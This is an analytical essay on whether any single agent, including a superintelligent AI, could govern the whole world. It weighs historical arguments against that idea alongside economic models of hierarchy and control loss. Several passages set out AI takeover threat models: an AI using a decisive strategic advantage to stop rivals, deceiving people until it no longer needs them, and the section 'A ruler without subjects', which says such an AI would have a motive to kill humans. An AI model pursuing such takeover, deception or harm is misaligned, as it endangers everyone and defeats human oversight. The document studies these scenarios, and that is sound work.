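# Can any single agent govern the whole world? The economic and historical arguments against it, and the replies

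## The idea of a single world ruler and the argument that none is possible

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and explained its political sense in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). According to Bostrom, such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach.

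Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad. A world dictatorship could be one, and so could a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Even a moral code could qualify. Suppose its followers must favour one another. Outsiders then gain by joining, and the code might spread until everyone lives by it and enforces it. If it coordinated the whole world's behaviour well enough, it would be a singleton. A singleton can contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might be almost invisible in daily life. This breadth matters because an argument that a global bureaucracy would be overwhelmed by its own paperwork hardly applies to a world that runs on a shared code.

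In Bostrom's account, all these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. His singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. He calls the question open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not, partly because political units have tended to grow over history and partly because better surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence would help a central power. He adds that wider use of cryptography could make strong central control harder.

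AI offers a faster route to world rule. An AI system that becomes good enough at AI research could improve its own design, and the improved system could carry out the next round more quickly. If the rounds go fast enough, one project could pull far ahead before anyone can copy it or stop it. The result might be a superintelligence, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. The first superintelligence might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. It could use that lead to keep everyone else from catching up, and so form a singleton.

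Whether an AI project could take over the world depends heavily on how fast its capabilities grow. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group discussion that Katja Grace opened in 2014, participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that a very fast jump could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant objected that the project would not have to outproduce everyone, since overpowering the armies that could stop it might be enough.

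The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. The arguments about size concern AI scenarios that end with one agent in charge, so they don't rule out an AI that destroys civilisation and perishes with it.

### Montesquieu, Rousseau and Kant on size

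People have suspected for centuries that a state can be too large to govern. The French political theorist Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that each form of government suits a state of a certain size. He thought a republic needs a small territory, because in a large one private fortunes grow and citizens lose sight of the common interest. A monarchy, in his view, should be of moderate size. If it is very large, the great nobles who live far from the prince may stop obeying him, because they have little reason to fear a government so distant and slow to act.

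Montesquieu argued that large empires need despotism for practical reasons. Orders take a long time to arrive, so the ruler must make decisions quickly to compensate. Nobody can watch a distant governor, so the ruler must keep him afraid. Larger territories have more unexpected events, so law must come from one person who can keep changing it. The same passage appears in an earlier essay, *Reflections on Universal Monarchy in Europe* (1734), where Montesquieu adds that without despotic power such an empire would break up, as its peoples tired of alien rule and returned to their own laws. He still thought large empires were possible, and believed Asia had always had them. He attributed this to its wide plains and, with less justification, to a "spirit of servitude" among its inhabitants.

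The 1734 essay also contains an argument about rivals, which is easy to confuse with the one about size. Montesquieu thought it all but impossible for any European nation to gain a lasting superiority like Rome's, because conquest now cost the victor more than it brought in, wealth and power kept shifting with trade, and every state quickly copied its neighbours' new weapons and taxes. This argument holds only while there are neighbours able to copy. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that nobody closes in time, so the argument would not apply to an AI that had one. The argument from size would still apply to that AI after the last rival had gone.

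Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a state too big for its constitution eventually collapses. Administration gets harder with distance, he thought, as a weight gets heavier at the end of a longer lever. The people must pay for an administration in each city, district and province, then for the great governments and viceroyalties, each tier costing more than the one below, and finally for the supreme administration, which leaves little for emergencies. The leaders have too much business to see anything for themselves, so clerks end up governing. Distant officials try to evade or exploit the central authority, and controlling them uses up the public's energy. One code of law cannot suit provinces with different customs and climates, but several codes cause confusion among people who move and marry across the boundaries.

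Rousseau also saw a reason for states to grow. Peoples press on their neighbours and soon swallow weak states, so a statesman has to balance this danger against that of growing too large. A world ruler would have no neighbours, and so would lack Rousseau's reason to grow. But no invader could attack while the treasury was empty, which is one of the ways Rousseau's overgrown states die, though rebellion could still bring the ruler down.

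Immanuel Kant gave the objection its most quoted form in the First Supplement to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so merging all states under one power would produce a soulless despotism and then anarchy. Every ruler would like to secure peace by ruling the whole world, he wrote, but nature prevents this by separating peoples through language and religion. Yet Kant also held that reason calls for a state of nations that would grow to include everyone. Because existing states refuse this in practice, he settled for an alliance against war whose members keep their independence, which would not be a singleton. Montesquieu's remedy might come closer. He thought that small republics, too weak to stand alone, could join in a confederate republic, and such a confederation would be a singleton if it held both of Bostrom's powers.

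It is unclear how much of Kant's case rests on size. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, reports that critics trace Kant's claim that a world state would be too large to govern to his limited historical experience. Fang thinks Kant's main worry was that despotism would be harder to resist in a world state. Public affairs would be too remote for ordinary people to stay interested in them, and a ruler without foreign enemies would have no need to leave subjects the freedom on which industry and commerce depend. If Fang is right, Kant's main argument is that a world state would be undesirable, which would hardly deter an aspiring despot or an indifferent machine.

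The point about limited experience somewhat weakens all three writers' arguments. They lived before the electric telegraph, and much of what they describe resulted from slow messages and officials nobody could check.

### The argument in four premises

The modern argument keeps Rousseau's concern with cost and adds a claim about AI. In what follows, the centre means whoever or whatever takes the highest decisions in a state, firm, empire or AI system. The premises are:

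1. The cost of control rises with the size of what the centre controls.
2. Beyond some size, that cost exceeds the gain.
3. That size is smaller than the world.
4. The limit holds for any agent, including an AI.

If all four are true, no single agent can govern the whole world, at least in some sense of "can".

Premise 1 proves little by itself, because a larger domain also brings in more revenue. The argument depends more on Premise 2, which could be about the cost of each new province or the cost of the whole empire. Suppose a ruler draws 10 units of revenue from every province, and the first province costs 1 unit to hold, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. From the eleventh province onwards, each new one costs more than it yields, but the surplus from the earlier provinces covers the loss. Total cost equals total revenue at nineteen provinces, when both are 190, and the empire runs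 at a loss from the twentieth. If the world has fifteen provinces, a ruler who cares only about revenue will stop at ten, with a surplus of 45 units, but one who wants the whole world can hold it and still have a surplus of 30. To show that world rule is unaffordable, the argument needs the cost of the whole to exceed the revenue from the whole. It is much easier to find evidence that further expansion loses money, but that evidence doesn't show that the whole empire would.

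Premise 3 depends on the size at which the rising cost exceeds the gain, and theory alone cannot determine that size. It might be the size of France or ten times the size of the Earth.

Economists, historians and political theorists have offered five kinds of ground for these premises:

- Scale adds layers of hierarchy, and part of the centre's intention gets lost each time an order or report passes through a layer.
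- Knowledge of the facts needed to direct an economy lies scattered among millions of people, and the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind can ever have it in full.
- Delay grows with distance, so a far-off centre acts on old news and its orders arrive late.
- Disloyalty is a risk wherever the centre works through subordinates who have aims of their own and whom it cannot fully watch.
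- The historical record contains no empire that covered the world, and the largest ones broke apart.

Some of these grounds support premise 4 much better than others. No amount of intelligence can remove the physical minimum on delay, although that minimum is small over earthly distances. The disloyalty historians describe is that of human governors and generals, and it carries over to an AI only if the AI's subordinates, or its own copies, would also have separate aims. The historical record covers only human rulers. Bostrom warns in the 2005 note against assuming that a singleton would share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to micro-manage. He says some possible singletons would have these faults and others might not. That is a fair caution, but it is not evidence that an AI would escape the problems, and someone who rejects premise 4 still has to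 go through the grounds and explain how it would.

"Control" can also mean looser or tighter rule, and the less a ruler tries to direct, the less the rising costs in premise 1 matter. Montesquieu quotes a Chinese author who blamed the fall of two dynasties on princes who wanted to govern everything directly, instead of keeping to general oversight as their ancestors had. Montesquieu also had to explain away Spain, an apparent exception to his claim that large empires need despots, because it had left its Italian and Flemish possessions under their own laws.

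### Impossible, unstable or not worth the cost

People who accept the argument may conclude that world rule is impossible. They may also draw a weaker conclusion, either that it could arise but would be unstable, or that an agent could maintain it but would lose by doing so.

The claim that no single agent could govern the whole world is the hardest to defend, because it requires the costs of governing to exceed the centre's resources before its rule covers the world, for every kind of agent and every degree of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* sorts objections to a global authority into those about feasibility, desirability and necessity, and only objections about feasibility could support this claim. Among older writers, Kant comes closest to making it when he remarks that nature keeps peoples apart. But his warning about despotism and anarchy describes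 what would happen once a universal monarchy existed.

That warning amounts to a claim of instability, as does Rousseau's image of a state crushed under its own weight. Bostrom suggests instead that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge before it grew. Anyone who claims instability also needs to estimate how long the decline would take. An empire that breaks up after two centuries has still ruled for that long, and people worried about AI takeover think a far shorter reign could do permanent harm.

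The claim that the drawbacks of world rule outweigh its benefits is the most modest of the three, and Bostrom grants part of it. He writes that extra layers of bureaucracy would be a heavy burden on some singletons, and that whether the gains from coordination would outweigh this burden depends on the singleton's structure and technology and on how severe the coordination problems are. The 2016 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a related argument, which it traces to Rousseau, that the process of creating a world government might do more harm than good.

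But whether expansion is worthwhile depends on what the ruler wants. In the example of the fifteen provinces, a ruler who feared any independent neighbour would take all fifteen and accept the smaller surplus. An AI might do the same if it saw every surviving rival as a danger to its plans. It might also be more willing to gamble. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the constraints that stop humans from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to artificial systems. Most people will not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and an AI might not share that reluctance.

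## Dominating a world and administering it

The claim that one agent could govern the world may mean only that the agent could stop anyone from overthrowing it, or it may mean that the agent could decide what every factory makes and how every family lives. The arguments about size are much stronger against the second claim than against the first, so it helps to split "governing the world" into four tasks, listed here from least to most demanding.

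| Task | What the ruler must know | How fast it must act | Subordinates it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing any rival | Who is building something that could overturn its rule | Before the threat is ready, which could mean years or hours | A force that can strike anywhere, and enough watchers to cover the places where threats arise |
| Extracting resources | Roughly what each region can pay | Once a harvest or a tax year | Few if local rulers collect the money, many if the ruler taxes people itself |
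| Directing production | What each workplace can make, what it needs and what people want | Daily or faster, as supplies and wants change | Managers in every workplace |
| Remaking society in detail | What people do, say and believe, at home as well as at work | Constantly, for a generation or more | Teachers, police and informers in every neighbourhood |

Domination, the first task, means being able to stop any rival or rebel from overturning one's rule, even if one leaves everything else alone. Administration means directing what people and resources do from day to day, and it includes directing production and remaking society. Extraction can be either, since a conqueror who accepts a yearly tribute administers almost nothing, while a state that taxes incomes has to keep track of every earner.

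Hayek's knowledge problem concerns the facts needed to direct production. A ruler who only wants to stop rivals needs almost none of these facts. Bostrom's singleton must do somewhat more, since its control extends to taxation and territory, but his definition does not require it to plan an economy.

### Two kinds of state power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with a Red Queen who can have anyone beheaded on a whim, provided the person is at hand. Chinese and Roman emperors had this sort of power, but their subjects were fairly safe once out of sight.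 Leaders of modern democracies have little despotic power, but they have the infrastructural power to tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and to enforce their will within a day almost anywhere in the country.

Much of the weakness of early rulers came from the difficulty of feeding an army on the march. Mann estimates that in the Near East, up to the time of Alexander the Great, an army could march only about 60 to 75 miles without outside supplies. Alexander and the Romans may have stretched this to nearly 100 miles, and nobody did better until the eighteenth century. Beyond that range, an army usually had to bargain with local allies for supplies. A ruler who wanted routine control without the army present had to bargain even more, so in practice even the most despotic rulers governed through local notables.

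Mann concludes that military force has two ranges. It can control everyday behaviour near the troops and along the main roads, but can secure only broad compliance over a much larger area. Tributary empires worked in this wider zone, where local rulers hand over tribute, perform acts of submission and perhaps send soldiers, knowing that a punitive expedition will follow if they stop. Mann's modern example is the Falklands War of 1982, in which Britain could defeat Argentina, and could have done so again, but could not give the islands a political future.

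The distinction between despotic and infrastructural power is a poor match for the distinction between domination and administration. A democratic world republic might stop every rival with very little despotic power, and an emperor with unlimited authority over everyone in his palace could still lose a distant province. To prevent rivals, a ruler has to be able to see and reach them, which takes infrastructural power, though perhaps only over a few targets. The ancient empires managed with little of it because their rivals needed armies, which are large, slow and hard to hide.

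### Ruling through local powers

Indirect rule means governing through local powers that keep their own government in return for obedience on a few matters. Ramusack (2008) writes in *The British construction of indirect rule* that empires from the Roman to the Soviet have used it to extend their influence with as few people and as little money as possible.

Rome had client kingdoms along its frontiers, and a review in The New York Review of Books of Edward Luttwak's *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* explains how these saved troops. Because the legions did not have to defend the whole perimeter, Rome could hold them back to both guard against revolt inside the empire and intimidate the clients. Rome managed the client kings with threats, diplomacy and subsidies, and seldom had to send soldiers. However, Kagan's *Redefining Roman Grand Strategy* (2006) reports that historians of the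 ancient world have shown Luttwak's account of Roman strategy to be inaccurate. Rome may never have planned to save troops this way, but it did rule through client kings for a long time.

The figures for British India are firmer. Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, counts about 680 princely states in 1910, with about 45% of the territory and 23% of the population, excluding Burma and Sind. From 1818 the princes could not declare war, deal with other states or employ Europeans without British permission. Many signed treaties limiting their armies, and most owed tribute, which in Iyer's sample ranged from nothing to 28% of a state's revenue. The princes kept their own courts, taxes and police, and the highest-ranking could sentence their own subjects to death. Britain could depose a prince for misrule, and often did. Under Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905,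 fifteen rulers lost their powers permanently or temporarily.

This took very few people. Fisher (1984), in *Indirect Rule in the British Empire*, describes how a single British Resident would control a state by giving its prince "advice". He compiled biographies of virtually every official who served in the political branch from the 1760s to 1857, 615 in all.

The arrangement gave Britain prevention and some extraction, but little else. The British usually waited for princes to adopt the laws and currency of British India voluntarily, although they asked the ruler of Panna to abolish widow burning. The princely states also raised more tax per head than the areas Britain ran directly, and the princes kept most of it, since tribute was 28% or less. Britain's political control may also have been less complete than the formal arrangement suggests. The India Forum's *India's Princes, the Ingenious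 Rebels against the Crown* argues that the label "indirect rule" is unfair to the princely states.

Counting only the 615 officials also understates the cost of indirect rule. Britain ruled the other 77% of the population directly and could draw soldiers and revenue from them. A world ruler that left most of the planet to local governments would need a base of its own large enough to pay for the force that kept those governments obedient.

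Rulers also tend to replace indirect rule with direct rule. Rome eventually annexed most of its clients. In India, by Iyer's count, Britain annexed 34 districts (on the 1991 map) between 1848 and 1856. It justified 28 of these annexations by the prince's misrule or his lack of a natural heir. Britain gave up the policy after 1857, when Indian soldiers in its army mutinied and many princes sent troops to help suppress them. Annexation was therefore a choice, and the princes Britain had left in power turned out to be useful allies. The Tokugawa shoguns kept indirect rule, governing Japan through semi-independent domains for over two centuries.

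### Preventing bombs without running countries

The control of nuclear materials is a modern attempt at prevention without administration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that states use these materials only for peaceful purposes, but has no say in how they run their schools, farms or courts. Covering nearly the whole world takes the agency relatively little work. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, and Nuclear Engineering International puts that year's work at more than 3,000 checks on over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

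The job is small because the materials are scarce. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to make, so inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of sites. They also have some time. In a letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) said it aimed to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, within one month.

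The results are mixed. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but no terrorist group or other private body is known to have ever had one. The IAEA could not draw a conclusion for 2024 about 15 of the 190 states because their agreements with it used an outdated text that limits what it can verify.

Iran is the clearest failure. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors back into them since. Inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, dates from the day the bombing began. *IAEA Chief Presses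 Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location. By November 2026 the agency had gone seventeen months without verifying the stockpile, against a goal of one month.

A world ruler would avoid some of this failure because it would have both inspectors and an army, whereas the IAEA works by consent and cannot force its way into a building. But the bombing wrecked the plants without revealing where the uranium was. To find a few hundred kilograms of hidden uranium, a ruler might have to search a whole country and question thousands of people, which takes much more infrastructural power than an air strike.

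### When dangerous technology is cheap

Bostrom thinks a superintelligent singleton could confine itself to a role like the inspectors'. It might be a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security, and leave the world's inhabitants to run everything else. It could also encourage variety among them if that served its goals. Bostrom takes a similar view of global governance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). To protect civilisation from its own inventions, a world authority must be able to prevent wars between great powers and control the most dangerous technologies, but it need not make states cooperate on a host of other issues.

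The same paper explains why prevention might be very demanding. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students would work out the secret from the ban itself. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces would remain everywhere. It would end up relying on informers, police raids on homes and constant digital monitoring. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the consequences, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 of them, and the authorities would have to stop practically every one.

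Bostrom's answer to such a threat is a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings in real time, and human officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or the police. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of its output. The figure is hypothetical, and we can't tell from it how many people the system would need. If the software wrongly flagged just one wearer in 10,000 each day, officers would have 800,000 false alarms to check, though an AI might check them instead. Bostrom also thinks there could be only hours or days of warning, so the system would have to be in place beforehand.

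In such a world the ruler must watch as many people, and act as quickly, as one trying to remake society. Indirect rule also becomes risky, since a single negligent local government could allow a catastrophe. The ruler still needs to know less than an economic planner, because it has to recognise only a few forbidden activities and doesn't have to know how much steel a town needs.

How much of this applies to an AI ruler depends on what could overthrow it. Bostrom is concerned with the devastation of civilisation, but an AI running on machines in many countries might survive the loss of several cities and might not care about losing them. Its most dangerous rival would probably be another AI. If building one takes huge data centres, the ruler can watch those much as inspectors watch enrichment plants. But the ruler would face the glass-and-battery problem again if someone could build a rival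 on an ordinary computer, because it would then have to watch every computer.

### The first AGI project as a world government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how world rule could come about without anyone setting up a world state. It considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and assumes that developers can make such systems do what they intend. Whoever runs the project would then decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and by default would control its successors too. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage unless others checked it in time. The project would then decide what happened in the world, including whether to hand power back.

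The note calls this speculative and says the outcome depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the gains in AI are. According to the note, a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state could monitor it and take it over. A government project would not face that obstacle, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. A coalition of governments would have fewer outside opponents and could include the entire chip supply chain.

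Forethought expects the winning project to focus mostly on prevention, and its argument does not require the project to remake society. The project could disarm every other military power without bloodshed, build an army very quickly, and stop others from developing superintelligence through sabotage, persuasion or force. Seizing the resources of space counts as extraction, but no one lives there to be taxed. Forethought also suggests that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy. It could do so without directing production, by supplying the machines and letting their users buy and sell as before.

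Evidence that central planning fails would therefore weaken Forethought's conclusion only a little, and much less than evidence that rivals could copy the technology, hide it or retaliate in time. The note does consider a fuller government in its recommendations. It favours a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes and a temporary constitution that the members would renegotiate after some years. The members would have to decide how much to administer.

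### A ruler without subjects

If machines can do more than 99% of the work, a ruler may no longer need human subjects. Every recorded empire depended on people to grow its food, pay its taxes and fight its wars, and those people could bargain, hide their harvests or rebel. An AI with its own robots, mines and power stations would have no reason to tax people or organise their work.

An AI that ignored people would still have to stop them from building a rival AI or attacking its power supply, much as an empire has to guard against dangerous neighbours. If the means of attack were easy to obtain, it might have to watch everyone. An AI that killed or wholly replaced the human population would not have this problem, so even an AI with no interest in ruling people would have a motive to kill them.

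Before that, the AI would still rely on people to run power stations and make chips. Until its machines could do everything, it would have to trade with people, deceive them or rule them, and most of the difficulties of governing humans would apply. If it needed them for only a few months, it could tolerate waste and disobedience that would ruin an empire over a century.

Even with no people left, the AI would have to run an economy, deciding which machines to build and where to send metal, and repairing whatever broke. Arguments about resentful provinces and tax evasion would no longer apply, but an instruction could still go wrong on its way to a distant mine, and information from the mine would still have to reach whoever made the decisions.

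## Costs of control that rise with size

Businesses, like empires, have to pass along orders and reports, and economists have studied the cost of this mostly in businesses. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase began by asking why firms exist, since prices can coordinate production without a boss. In the Lancashire cotton industry of his day, for example, a weaver could rent a room and power and get a loom and yarn on credit. But using a market has costs, because people have to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm avoids much of this cost by replacing many contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to obey the employer within certain limits.

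Coase gave three reasons why a single firm might not take over all production, even though firms save money in this way. Each extra transaction may cost more to organise than the one before. A manager with more to manage may put workers and materials to worse use. And a large firm may have to pay more for what it needs, for instance because some people would rather run a small business than a department of a big one. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction costs as much as buying the same thing on the market or leaving it to another firm. Coase expected organising to cost more when a firm's activities are far apart or unlike one another, and when prices are likely to change.

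This limits how much a world ruler can administer. A ruler who reached the limit could leave the remaining work to markets, tax them and keep the army. Rulers also have less reason than firms to stop at the limit. Coase remarked that firms arise voluntarily because they are more efficient, whereas a state imposes its planning on industry. An oversized government without rivals has less to spend, but it doesn't lose business to cheaper competitors as an oversized firm does.

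Canback's *Limits of Firm Size* collects observations that point to some limit on the size of firms. The economist George Stigler argued that if size were a great advantage, small companies would soon disappear, and they have not. But firms don't seem to have one ideal size. If they did, a growing economy would mainly add new firms. Robert Lucas observed instead that existing firms meet most changes in demand by growing or shrinking. Together these observations suggest that size makes little difference to costs over a wide range, which is only weak evidence that costs rise steeply.

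### Williamson's model of a chain of command

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, proposed that costs rise with size because one manager can supervise only so many people. A growing firm therefore has to add layers, and some of what the top manager intends gets lost at each one. Williamson thought this control loss would occur even if every subordinate shared the top manager's aims.

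Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and arguments along a chain by word of mouth. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions often turned into their opposites, yet the participants thought they had passed on everything important. In another example, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat. These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for a modern organisation, which can send the same written order to everyone. But people misread written orders too, and no top manager can read everything that comes back.

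In the model, each superior directly supervises *s* subordinates, a number called the span of control, and the firm has *n* levels, counting the top. The bottom level therefore has s^(n−1) workers. A fraction α of the superior's intention survives each step down. An order takes n−1 steps to reach the bottom, so the fraction that arrives is α^(n−1). If a perfectly directed worker produces one unit, the firm's output is (αs)^(n−1).

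Now let *w* be a worker's wage, and suppose each level earns β times as much as the level below. As long as β is well below *s*, the total wage bill is very close to w·s^n/(s−β). If *p* is the value of a unit of output after paying for materials, the firm's surplus is:

p(αs)^(n−1) − w·s^n/(s−β)

Each new level multiplies the wage bill by *s* but multiplies output only by αs, which is smaller. Wages therefore overtake output eventually, and there must be a best size. Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero shows that the firm reaches this size when:

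α^(n−1) = (w/p) × s/(s−β) × ln(s)/ln(αs)

Suppose that managers have ten subordinates each, that each level earns 1.5 times as much as the one below, and that a perfectly directed worker produces output worth three times his wage. The best size then depends enormously on α.

| Intention surviving each layer | Intention surviving ten layers | Most profitable number of workers | Number at which the firm breaks even |
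|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 5,500 | 16,000 |
| 90% | 35% | 275 million | 770 million |
| 91% | 39% | 3 billion | 8.4 billion |
| 99% | 90% | about 10^93 | about 10^93 |

The model predicts a medium-sized company when α is 80%, but at 99% it predicts a firm with more workers than the observable universe has atoms, which in practice is no limit. Williamson proved that a best size exists whenever α is less than one, but not that this size is smaller than the world. Showing that would require a very accurate measurement of α, because raising it from 90% to 91% is enough for a firm with 8.2 billion workers to break even.

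### Ten layers for the whole world

If each person supervises ten others, a ruler needs about ten layers to reach all 8.2 billion people on Earth. If 90% of the ruler's intention survives each layer, 35% reaches the bottom. If 99% survives each layer, 90% reaches the bottom. Reports have to come back up through the same layers, and if the losses are the same, 12% and 82% survive the round trip.

A ruler might reduce the number of layers by giving each superior more subordinates. With a span of 100, five layers would be enough, and 59% of an order would get through even at 90% a layer. But a superior with 100 subordinates has less time to explain things to each, so α would probably fall.

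If control loss makes a world government impossible, it should come close to making China's government impossible too, since that government already covers 1.4 billion people. If each official supervises ten people, nine layers would reach only a billion, so a chain of command covering everyone in China needs a tenth layer, and ten layers could cover the whole world. Without rounding to whole layers, China needs about three-quarters of a layer fewer than the world. If each layer passes on 90% of an order, 38% of it would reach an average Chinese citizen, compared with 35% for an average person worldwide.

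China's example shows that the number of layers is a poor reason to think that a government of 1.4 billion people is possible but one of 8.2 billion isn't. The other 6.8 billion would be harder to govern mainly because they have their own states, armies and languages, which Williamson's model leaves out. But China's example doesn't show that anyone could direct the whole world's work, because the Chinese government leaves much of its economy to private firms and markets.

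### Why communication costs are not enough

If every member of an organisation had to talk to every other member, the number of conversations would grow with the square of its size, and members of a large organisation would soon have no time for anything else. A chain of command avoids this. If each supervisor oversees ten people, the organisation needs one extra layer each time it grows tenfold, so its depth grows only with the logarithm of its size. The share of supervisors also hardly changes, at about one for every nine workers whether the organisation has a thousand people or a billion.

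Control loss therefore limits growth only weakly. If 90% of an order survives each layer, doubling the size of the organisation makes each worker only about 3% less effective. If 99% survives, the loss is 0.3%. Total output keeps rising because each new layer multiplies the number of workers by ten. The firm in Williamson's model stops growing only because its wage bill rises slightly faster than its output.

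So communication costs alone can't explain why so many organisations stop growing, or decline, while still far smaller than China. Something else must make large organisations less effective, perhaps that people inside them pursue their own aims. Everyone in a small firm does badly if it fails, but in a large firm that seems certain to survive, an ambitious manager may gain more by defeating colleagues than by helping the firm, and the people who should notice have too much to watch.

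McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, model a firm in which subordinates know more than their superiors about what the firm can do and use this knowledge to keep some of the gains for themselves. The owner can recover part of these gains only by paying managers less than the full value of what they add, which makes the firm less efficient. This inefficiency grows with the length of the hierarchy, so it limits the firm's size even if every message arrives intact.

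Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, argue that control decays over time. They simulate one superior and one completely honest subordinate. The superior can only ask good questions if she knows what is going on. When a few messages go wrong, her questions get worse, so the answers get worse, and eventually she doesn't know enough to see what the problem is. In eight of ten runs, each covering 100 decisions, control collapsed suddenly and for good. It collapsed in the other two when they ran for longer.

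The result depends on one choice in the model. When the quality of the subordinate's answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, control went up and down without collapsing. It collapsed only after van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn made answers get worse faster than questions, by raising the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2. They justify this with experiments in which people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them, and they acknowledge that a theoretical model like theirs proves nothing. The simulation has only two people in it, so if it is right, even a business with one employee will eventually become uncontrollable. It is therefore little evidence about the effect of size.

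### When workers know that someone is watching

*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz 1978) objects that whether control loss limits a firm's size depends on how the firm supervises its employees. The number of levels in the hierarchy doesn't limit the firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work, but it may if they can.

Suppose a supervisor divides her day equally among ten workers. If they can see her coming, each can work for a tenth of the day and rest for the remainder. She may likewise do her rounds only when her own boss is watching, so the loss grows with every level. But if she checks the workers through a hidden camera at random moments, a worker who rests at any point risks being caught and fired. A high enough wage then makes it worth his while to work all day. The same method works on the supervisor and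 everyone above her, so effort need not fall as the hierarchy gets taller. Calvo and Wellisz also use this analysis to explain why firms pay people at higher levels more even when they are no more able than those below them.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this argument, saying that it needs bold extra assumptions and that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981. In any case, the objection was about effort, and hidden checks don't help a hardworking official who has misunderstood an order. But where laziness is the main problem, a ruler with constant electronic surveillance would be close to the case in which Calvo and Wellisz found no limit, because software can check everyone at unpredictable times, which human supervisors could never do.

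### The best number of countries

States also have a problem that firms can mostly avoid, because an employee who dislikes a company's policies can leave, while everyone in a country has to live under the same laws. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) models this as a tradeoff in which a larger country can spread the cost of its courts, army and civil service over more taxpayers but also contains more people who want a different kind of government.

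In the model, the world's population is spread evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position stands for both where they live and what they want from a government. Each government costs *k*, however many people it serves. A citizen right beside the capital gets a benefit *g* from the government, and a citizen at distance *d* gets *gad* less, where *a* is the rate at which the benefit shrinks with distance.

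The best arrangement is a set of equal countries with their capitals in the middle, as Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, explains in a later version of the model. If there are *N* countries, each has length 1/N. The distance to the capital runs from zero to 1/(2N), so on average it is 1/(4N). The total cost to the world is then:

Nk + ga/(4N)

More countries mean more governments to pay for, but less distance between governments and citizens. Setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives k = ga/(4N²), so the best number of countries is N = ½√(ga/k). If *ga* is 100 and *k* is 1, the best number is five, with costs of 5 for governments and 5 for distance. A single world state would cost 1 for government and 25 for distance.

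A world state is best if it costs no more than two states would. One state costs k + ga/4 and two cost 2k + ga/8, so one is at least as good when *k* is ga/8 or more. In the example, a government would have to cost 12.5 instead of 1. (The formula for *N* gives 1.41 at this point, but countries come in whole numbers.)

So the model allows a world state, depending on how the cost of government compares with the cost of disagreement. We can't tell from the model which is larger in reality. Etro gets at least two countries by assuming a high enough cost of disagreement, "to make the problem interesting".

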